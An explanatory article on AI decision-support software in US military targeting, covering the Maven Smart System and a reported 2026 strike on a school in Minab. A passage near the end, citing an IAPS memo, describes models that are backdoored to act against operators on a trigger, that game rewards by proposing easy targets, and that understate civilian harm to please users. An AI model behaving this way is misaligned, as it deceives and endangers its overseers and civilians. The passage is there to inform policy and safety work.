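# AI decision support in military planning: the new risks it brings and the human errors it would replace

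## What AI decision support does in military planning

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend options to people who then decide. Armed forces use it to merge intelligence from many sources, recognise objects in images, propose and rank targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, traces decision-support software back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees that people wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

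Whether such software makes planning safer depends on how it affects operational risk, which is the chance that a plan or its execution fails or causes unintended harm, weighted by how bad the result would be. Planning without AI carries this risk too, because planners misjudge, have more material than they can read, and rely on outdated records. An AI-DSS may remove some of these errors, add others, and change how carefully people check the information they receive.

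### The planning steps

The officers on a commander's staff work out plans and turn the commander's choice into orders. US forces teach them a fixed sequence for this work. *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary of doctrine from The Lightning Press, lists seven steps for joint operations: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order. The US Army's sequence is nearly the same. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes it from receipt of the mission to the operations order.

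In mission analysis, the staff establishes what higher headquarters wants done, with which forces and by when, and what to assume about the enemy. It then develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans that it compares before the commander chooses one. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, from the Marine Corps Association, gives five criteria for a course of action: it must be feasible with the means at hand, acceptable given the losses and resources it would involve, suitable to the mission, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete, covering every task.

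Next the staff wargames each candidate course of action against the enemy's likely responses. A planning text from the Sri Lanka Navy describes wargaming as the most reliable way to understand and improve a course of action short of carrying it out, because it exposes weaknesses and shows where the plan may need a fallback. The staff scores the surviving candidates against set criteria, the commander decides, and the staff writes the order. A wrong assumption in mission analysis is especially harmful because every candidate rests on it, so comparing them will not reveal it.

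Staffs do not always do this well. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) described a newer edition of the Army handbook as an attempt to reverse "negative" trends in training exercises. He also reported that staffs did better when they had practised the process beforehand.

### The targeting cycle

Plans that involve strikes also depend on the targeting cycle, the repeated steps of finding, checking, approving, striking and assessing targets. The cycle has two modes.

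Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance, such as a bridge or a headquarters. Analysts collect intelligence on the site, record its function, and nominate it as a target. Target vetting follows, to check whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current. Lawyers review whether a strike would be lawful, specialists estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Planners assign a weapon and a unit. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, and planners use their findings in the next round of targeting.

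Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. The steps are the same, but the staff may have only minutes to complete them. The information is fresh, but there is little time for anyone to take a second look. For planned targets, the danger is that the record is out of date, because a building can change hands during the years it sits on a list.

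### What the software does at each step

AI decision support first combines data from different sources. Drone video, radar returns, intercepted calls and written reports arrive in incompatible formats. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes by carrying printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said 97 percent of the time went into gathering data, which left 3 percent for analysis. The figure is his own recollection of a problem he was appointed to fix, but the complaint is common.

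The next step is recognition. A computer-vision model trained on labelled images marks what looks like a vehicle or a launcher, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The main argument for automating this step is the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Some systems do only one recognition task. Clearview AI, for example, has offered Ukraine software that matches faces against images collected from the internet, though Wood and colleagues call its overall reliability unclear.

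*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical case in which a system both ranks targets and pairs them with weapons. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from people living nearby, and returns a ranked list. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one entry and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence shows that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the one munition available has a larger blast radius. The system recalculates the estimate of civilian harm. The officers, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must weigh that harm against the chance that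 the target escapes.

Large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of it, bring software into the earlier planning steps as well. Wood and colleagues write, with some caution, that vendors advertise them for producing clear briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. Sean Batir, a former technical chief of the Maven programme, has said that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. A model's ability to draft a briefing or a course of action does not guarantee the quality of the draft.

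### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense's main AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and builds the system today. The wider programme is also called "Maven", and its recognition models are among the many sources the Maven Smart System uses.

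Maven users see a map on which yellow boxes mark detections from live video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same software. This work used to run across several programs, and the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

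Maven's use has grown quickly. In May 2024 a Palantir executive told Breaking Defense (2024) that a new contract would take the number of users from hundreds to thousands. By May 2025 there were reportedly more than 20,000. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the latest increase to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, during which a strike hit a school in Minab. His total does not show how many people use the system regularly. Some 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A licence dated October 1, 2026 has since opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

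In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since, but did not give a new figure. Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO has bought its own version, and Poland has signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million to supply its entire armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

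Palantir can replace the language model inside Maven, which so far has been Claude, made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A federal judge permanently blocked that label in August, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026). If the model is replaced, earlier tests of Maven's reliability may no longer hold.

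Claims about Maven's performance mostly concern speed and manpower. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no count of wrong targets before or after Maven to support that.

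### Advice and autonomous weapons

An AI-DSS produces a recommendation that a person must act on before anything happens, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reflects this distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. The reasoning is that such software only informs a human decision, so human judgement over the use of force stays intact.

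Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject that reasoning because the software shapes the decision before the human enters it, by choosing which targets to show, in what order and with what confidence. They want the directive to require that operators review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the cycle, and that a named person be accountable for each engagement. Their objection is strongest where a user can go from detection to strike order on one screen within minutes. It is weaker in deliberate planning, where several people outside the software examine the same target over days. In both cases, the legal boundary determines who formally decides but not how often the decision is wrong.

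### A yardstick for the comparison

An uncaught error is a wrong recommendation or record that passes every check and is acted on. The number to expect is

**expected uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − c)**

where N is the number of decisions, p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that checks catch. Of N decisions, N × p start from a wrong recommendation. Checks remove a share c of those, and 1 − c get through. The formula applies equally to a staff without AI, where the recommendation comes from an analyst instead of a program.

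Several terms from research on people and machines fit into this formula:

- **Automation bias** means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, including failing to act because it gave no alert. It lowers c, because people who trust the output check it less.
- **Algorithm aversion** is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves to be followed. Planners who do this fall back on their own judgement and its error rate, so a more accurate program gains them little.
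- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it is used. It raises p. A model that learned to spot tanks in desert images may do worse in snow, and a p from the test range will then be too low.
- **Shared-cause error** means many wrong outputs that come from one fault, such as a bad model or database, and so occur together.

Errors with a shared cause need separate attention because the formula gives only the average number of errors. The chance that any one decision ends in an uncaught error is q = p × (1 − c). If errors are independent, their total has mean Nq and variance Nq(1 − q). If a single fault makes either all N decisions wrong or none, the mean is still Nq, but the variance is N²q(1 − q), which is N times as large. Two planning systems can therefore have the same expected number of errors while one makes a few errors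 regularly and the other makes none for long periods, then many at once. Human staffs also make shared-cause errors, since analysts who all consult the same outdated database will repeat the same mistake.

The new way of planning yields fewer uncaught errors than the old one only if

**N(new) × p(new) × (1 − c(new)) < N(old) × p(old) × (1 − c(old))**

All six quantities matter, but most public arguments include only one or two. A vendor's accuracy figure helps estimate p(new) but doesn't account for how many more decisions the software makes possible. An inquiry into one terrible strike shows that an error got through, without giving N. If a human approves every target, a check exists, but the value of c is still unknown. The quantities also affect each other. If the same number of people must review more targets in a day, each target gets less time, so a rise in N will tend to lower c.

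The formula counts a misjudged fuel requirement and a strike on an occupied school as one error each, so the harm from each error has to be weighed separately. A planning system could make half as many errors and still do more damage if the remaining errors were the serious ones.

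## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Critics and defenders of AI decision support both cite the strike, because outdated records, hurried commanders and trust in software all appear to have contributed to it. The Pentagon has investigated but has published no findings. Public information about the targeting comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, though anyone can check the commercial satellite images and the lists of the dead.

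### The strike and the death toll

The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, which US forces were attacking that morning. The teachers had heard about the war and were sending the children home. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, collected the survivors' accounts. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class said the first missile came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Many parents said they had at most half an hour's notice to fetch their children.

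The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images showing signs of at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres that included the school and other buildings. In March, two people briefed on the military's first findings told CNN that the likely cause was outdated information about the base (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on the US target list. The error therefore lay in choosing the target, and even a perfectly accurate weapon could not have prevented it.

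Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182. Iranian officials reported at least 165 civilians dead, according to NPR (Lonsdorf, 2026). In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. He said this replaced an earlier total of 168 dead, so state media may have reported a count of all victims as a count of children. Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

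Airwars looks for independent sources for each name. By October it had identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children, none older than 13. This is the best-documented count, and later press accounts also give 123 children. Boys had their classes on the ground floor, and the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

### How the record stayed wrong

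Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a July 2026 CNN investigation summarised in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, dated the walls and entrances to around 2017. Images from the following year showed brightly painted buildings, a football field and assembly areas, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which cites Bloomberg's account. The school also had a website.

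In 2019 a US analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded the observation in a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Democratic senators described this sequence in a July 13 letter demanding the investigation's report (U.S. Senate, 2026), but the letter cites press reports and so adds no independent confirmation.

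Linking the tool to the database might have brought the 2019 remark to the people who needed it, but the lack of a link does not explain why later reviewers left the record unchanged. Some may have worked from poor images. The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, but commercial images already showed the football field in 2018. Either the military's images were older than reported, they lacked the necessary detail, or someone failed to recognise the school in them.

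Planners used records from two databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a newer platform that uses AI and is meant to replace MIDB eventually. The replacement was incomplete when the war began, and Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence came from both databases. Moving an outdated record to a newer database does not correct it unless someone rechecks the site during the move.

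The New York Times (2026) reported in March that US Central Command built the strike coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Accounts differ on how the data described the building. Most say it was listed as an IRGC facility, but one of The Washington Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot. None of these descriptions would have led an officer to expect children there.

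### The warnings before the war

Analysts tried to update the Iranian records before the strikes began but did not finish. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's July investigation. Analysts updated mobile and high-threat sites first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left fixed sites for later.

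That order of priorities made military sense because a launcher can move within hours and can fire on US forces. It also rested on the assumption that the record of a fixed site stays useful, but after a decade planners may have the right location and know little about who is inside. The analysts' priorities protected US forces and left civilians in fixed buildings more exposed.

The analysts also had little time. CNN's three sources said that senior Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly, both in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it started. 袁 (2026) relays their account in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg likewise said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to settle the target list. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in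 the first 24 hours.

Both databases carried warnings that planners had to update the Iranian records before using them. Adding such a site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to Actualno's *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's report. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the one in Minab. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

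If this account is right, the targeting process had a check designed for this kind of error. The check flagged the record as doubtful and required a person to decide, and that person let the record through. The warning could have raised the catch rate c in the formula for uncaught errors, but only if someone had acted on it.

The warning would have been easier to act on if few other sites carried one, because an officer could have ordered a fresh look at each. If hundreds did, the warning would have been a poor guide to which site had become a school, and the realistic choice would have been to delay many strikes or accept the risk on all of them. Nobody has published the number, but CNN's sources say many low-priority records were out of date when the war began, which suggests that many sites carried warnings. The same backlog could also have put wrong sites on the list besides the school,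 which is the known example.

### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such errors. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme was meant to improve planning before attacks and to assess civilian harm afterwards. About 200 people once worked on it, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica reported that the programme was moving towards full implementation until Trump administration officials stalled it in 2025. Former staff told the outlet that about 90 percent of the mission was gone, leaving most commands with no more than one adviser. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts.

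CNN's and Bloomberg's sources both list the cuts among the causes. That is plausible, but no published evidence shows that a full team would have caught the error. Ten people could not have studied more than 1,000 targets closely in the time available. They could have searched for schools and clinics near the fixed sites with old records, and in Minab an internet search or a recent image might have been enough to reveal the school. But reviewers had already looked at this site several times without correcting the record, so extra staff would have helped only if they had looked at different sources.

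The cuts also make it harder to compare planning with and without AI. Central Command went to war with new software and fewer civilian-protection specialists, so the campaign's errors cannot all be attributed to the software.

### The investigations

The military knew early that it had probably hit the school. Bloomberg reported, according to the Hindustan Times, that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. A US official also told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review after a strike, and the results pointed to US responsibility.

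In the third stage, the DIA normally goes through all the imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Another source told CNN that both could have gone ahead together. That source linked the omission to a dispute in 2025, when a third-stage review contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the DIA's director later lost his post.

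The Pentagon opened the independent inquiry into how the mistake happened in March, under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Meanwhile, according to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with the service members involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use them to avoid a repeat.

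In October, aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on November 3, and the Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December. The House and the Senate have both drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand it over. Trump has said he doubts a report can be conclusive, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could have caused the strike.

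Human rights bodies have judged the strike under the law, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so, and calls for a congressional hearing on the role of AI in targeting. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and wants investigators to examine whether AI played a part. It also asked Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

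A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding does not depend on whether a program or a person was at fault, and a commander who relies on software still has to take feasible precautions.

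### Humans, software or data

Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI, in March 2026. The argument for this view is that a staff working from printed lists, without AI, could have made all the main mistakes. People classified the site as military, recorded the correction where nobody would find it, failed to update the database in later reviews and approved the target despite a warning. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Former officials made a similar point about the war as a whole in O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

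That defence is incomplete, because a program can work as designed and still make an error more likely if its users expect a function it does not have or if it produces targets faster than they can check them. The Minab case alone cannot show whether planners without Maven would have attacked fewer sites and checked each one better. A later section covers the evidence on pace.

Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry had a different emphasis, telling Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be automation bias, with staff taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. Experiments have found similar behaviour in other settings, but the evidence here is thin because it consists of unnamed officials' descriptions of what other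 people believed. The officials have not said how many staff expected the system to flag such problems, or whether anyone skipped a check because of it.

Palantir rejects any share of the blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but said that users can come to expect more from an AI system than its contract promises. Palantir has an obvious interest in this reply, but the division of duties it describes seems to be real. If government staff believe that the software is checking the data while Palantir considers that to be the staff's job, errors in the data may go unnoticed.

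Some accounts give AI a larger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, which Senator Tim Kaine sent to Hegseth on July 24, concerns "preselected lists of targets" that included the school. Both can be true if planners drew up the lists from old records and the software then sorted or ranked the entries. No public account shows that a model proposed the school as a target, and it is unclear whether any AI system moved it up the list.

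### Whether the CNN and Bloomberg accounts fit together

CNN's sources say commanders saw warnings and bypassed them, while Bloomberg's sources say staff expected Maven to warn them. If the databases already displayed a warning about the school's record, it is unclear what staff still expected Maven to add.

One possible answer is that the existing warnings concerned only the age of a record. An old record may still be correct, and the same warning would appear whether the site was still a base or had become a school. Staff may have counted on Maven to compare each record with newer images and reports and pick out the sites that had changed. If so, the two accounts support each other, because an officer who believes that the software will catch the changed sites has less reason to stop for a general warning about age.

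The accounts may also describe different people. According to Common Dreams, CNN reported that senior military officials received the messages about outdated intelligence. Bloomberg's report concerns some Central Command personnel, who may have worked with the list after a commander had approved it. It is unknown whether they could still see the warnings. Aydogan places the alerts in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", and no public account establishes whether they also appeared on Maven's screens.

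Whether Maven displayed the warnings affects the comparison with planning by people alone. If the warnings in the older databases were lost when the records passed into Maven, then merging the data created a new risk. If Maven did display the warnings, the failure was that people did not act on them.

One account may also be misleading. Officers could shift blame to the software, and intelligence analysts to the commanders who overruled them. The sources' names and posts are secret, so readers cannot judge how much such motives affected what they said. The two accounts agree on the outdated record, the pressure for speed and the cuts in civilian-protection staff. They differ on what people saw on their screens and how they interpreted it. Records of who opened the file and who overrode the warning could help resolve those differences.

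Palantir's actions after the strike favour the first explanation. According to a source in Bloomberg's account, the company built new tools for rechecking the intelligence behind a target. The tools look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to do something close to this all along, which suggests that in February it either lacked the function or performed it poorly. Palantir's actions do not show that commanders bypassed the warnings because they trusted Maven, and no source has publicly said that they did.

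The tools could reduce errors like the one at Minab, because a program can quickly compare a thousand records with recent images, a tedious task for a person. No results are public, so it is not known what share of wrong records the tools catch or how many false alarms they raise. They also need access to the right data, which for the school would have been either a recent image of the site or the analyst's 2019 remark, left in a separate tool.

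## Three views of whether AI makes planning safer

People disagree about whether AI decision support makes military planning safer overall, though hardly anyone calls it harmless and few want armed forces to give it up. Supporters think it removes more error than it adds, because staffs overlook things, tire, and cannot read everything they collect. Critics think it adds more, because people don't have time to check its advice properly. Others, including researchers at Georgetown University, think it mostly shifts risk from one place to another, and that whether the total rises or falls depends on the organisation using it.

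The three views differ on how AI affects the terms in the formula for uncaught errors, N × p × (1 − c). Supporters expect p, the share of recommendations that are wrong, to fall, and the time saved to raise c, the share of errors caught. Critics expect c to fall and N, the number of decisions, to rise. The Georgetown researchers hold that N and c depend largely on commanders' choices.

### The case that AI removes more error than it adds

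US staffs still do much of their planning in spreadsheets and slides. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that at almost every command they dealt with, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system behind the command's targeting.

Air planning is their most detailed example. US forces plan each day's sorties over a 72-hour cycle and lock the target list 36 hours before the mission. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft off another mission, which then needs replacements, and so on. Suppose the late target requires four long-range missiles that only specially qualified aircrew may fire. A squadron has two free F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two free pilots. But the squadron keeps their qualification records in its own files, so a planner elsewhere has to call and ask. If the planner guesses instead and is wrong,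 the squadron will not be able to fly the strike.

With such records in one database, software could spot the problem at once and work out the knock-on changes in minutes, as parcel companies do when an urgent package arrives. It would also prevent the errors people make when they retype figures or open an old version of a file. The full system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose does not exist yet, and it would depend on units handing over data they have long been reluctant to share. Staffs could use the time saved to respond faster, or to review plans and compare more options, but the safety argument works only if they spend a good part of that time on review.

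Supporters make the same argument for checking old target records. After Minab, The Decoder noted that automatically comparing records with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

Some of the most careful support comes from researchers who study civilian harm. One is Larry Lewis, formerly of the State Department, who leads the civilian-harm programme at CNA, a US research organisation, and founded its Center for Autonomy and AI (Lawfare, *Larry Lewis*). In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) asked how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians. Most of the debate about AI in war had been about how to stop it from being indiscriminate.

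CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations, each involving at least one of 12 "pathways to harm". AI does best on specific, well-defined problems, so CNA's researchers break the broad problem of civilian harm into these pathways and look for a tool to fit each. CNA (2022) says many of the techniques already work in other fields, and also warns that no solution will eliminate the risk. The method identifies where a tool could help, but a tool that seems to fit a pathway may still fail in the field. CNA lists clients with different stakes in the answer, including the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the technology, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

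RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) makes a similar argument for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. They could fill "inevitable gaps in human cognition" that lead to civilian harm, if people use them judiciously and alongside human expertise. In one example, from a training exercise, a "cyber recon team" analysed social media, found signs of a planned ambush and steered a combat unit away from it. RAND wants the Pentagon to use the same kind of analysis to protect civilians.

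Supporters also have a legal argument. Besides taking precautions, attackers must assess the information available to them from all sources. If they collect more than people can read, software that processes the rest may help them comply. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and introduced with its own observations, acknowledges this argument, though the ICRC is wary of the technology.

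Military users tend to stress speed. On March 11, 2026, eleven days after the Minab strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Cooper commands the forces whose targeting is in dispute, so he has a reason to defend their tools. His statement supports a claim about safety only if officers use the time saved on collating data to make better judgments.

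Palantir has the clearest financial interest. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects vendors' descriptions of their products. In its description, Palantir promises "intelligent, fast decision making" from an organisation's own data, but makes no claim about how many errors the software prevents.

The argument for AI is hardest to make in the war room, where political leaders and senior commanders decide whether to use force at all. Even given the known risks, including over-reliance, lost skills and blurred responsibility, AI might still be useful there because of how commanders make decisions. Sjøgren concluded in 2022, from interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, that commanders rely heavily on intuition. Intuition lets experts act quickly, but it also leads them to make predictable errors.

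When time is very short, the US Army's planning handbook allows a commander to have the staff develop only one course of action, often chosen by instinct. Before that choice, a program could rank a wider range of options against the terrain, the weather and the forces available. It could also draw diagrams to help the commander picture how a manoeuvre would unfold. According to the handbook, tired commanders begin to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on. Wearable sensors could warn advisers that they are exhausted, which people often fail to notice in themselves.

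A person can make the devil's advocate argument without recommending the use of AI in military planning. The argument shows that AI could bring some benefit in the war room, but it doesn't establish whether that benefit outweighs the risks. It also depends on developers being able to train a model on past battles and their outcomes, although data on combat is scarce.

### The case that AI adds more error than it removes

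Critics' first objection is that AI can narrow the human role. In a staff without AI, one analyst might identify a vehicle, another judge whether it is a threat and a third estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and each of them could object. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report for the ICRC, argues that a complex system can merge these steps into a single output, leaving the person at the end able only to approve or reject a proposed use of force. That person is in effect deciding whether to trust the system, which gets harder with each step the system takes over. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap.

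Even a conscientious officer can fall into automation bias. Training might reduce it, but Holland Michel argues that users who are willing to examine an output may still be unable to, because they cannot see the assumptions and uncertainties inside it. An officer with no second source and no time to look for one has little to check the advice against.

The errors may also be unfamiliar. Older decision-support programs follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, so testers can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. Systems that learn from data form their own rules. According to Holland Michel, they can fail in ways that are "impossible to anticipate in testing", and one early mistake can affect every later step. Enemies will try to provoke such failures, and can change their behaviour so quickly that the training data goes out of date.

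In a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a particular trigger appears. Even without enemy interference, developers might accidentally reward a system for proposing easy, low-value targets, or for plans that fit existing doctrine but work badly against an irregular opponent. A model might also understate civilian harm because its users would welcome a lower figure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that such failures could plausibly affect military systems, not that they have.

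A more accurate system could still make planning more dangerous if people check it less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a staff without AI gets 10 percent of its recommendations wrong and catches 80 percent of those errors, so 2 errors get through in every 100 decisions. If software halves the error rate to 5 percent but its users catch only half of the errors, 2.5 get through. If the staff also makes three times as many decisions, 7.5 errors get through in the time it once took to make 100 decisions. This is why critics don't accept an accuracy figure alone as evidence that AI makes planning safer.

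In *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Klaus explains how staff could come to check results less without anyone ordering it. Once a system produces plans in a fraction of the usual time, its pace becomes normal. Staff who want to verify a result then hold everyone up, and their peers may press them to stop. Klaus adds that people who rarely assess intelligence reports by hand will lose the skill and be poor replacements when the system fails. Armed forces already know that slowing down can save lives. The ICRC cites US Army guidance from 2016 in support of "tactical patience", waiting for a clearer picture before attacking.

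*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) also warns that civilian harm can come to seem normal where such software is used routinely. It reports that Maven now includes xAI's language model Grok as well as Anthropic's Claude. The choice of model matters to Shoker and Dorsey. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), they see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a contest over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University.

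Witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Most of these critics hold a milder position than the label suggests. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of the US, Ukrainian and Israeli cases, accepts that speed and scale might bring humanitarian advantages. The ICRC grants that well-designed and well-used systems could help commanders. It objects to relying on a single output for a legal judgement, such as whether a building is a lawful target. It wants users to be able to challenge an output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate. The ICRC exists to protect people in war, so it probably gives civilian harm more weight than lost military advantage.

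### What IAPS asks the Pentagon to change

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the most specific demands. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. The new rules would require careful human review, a named person accountable for each engagement, logs, and a readable record of the model's reasoning. Lawyers would also have to review each system as a "means or method of warfare", which would subject it to the legal checks for new weapons.

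The second group concerns research. A Pentagon team is due to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models under the 2026 defence authorisation act, and the memo recommends more money for testing before that framework is ready. It also proposes automated tools that find and repair tampering, a secure data centre for running and adjusting models, and simulated "military ranges". On these ranges, testers would measure whether a system follows its operators' intent when time is short or a conflict threatens to escalate.

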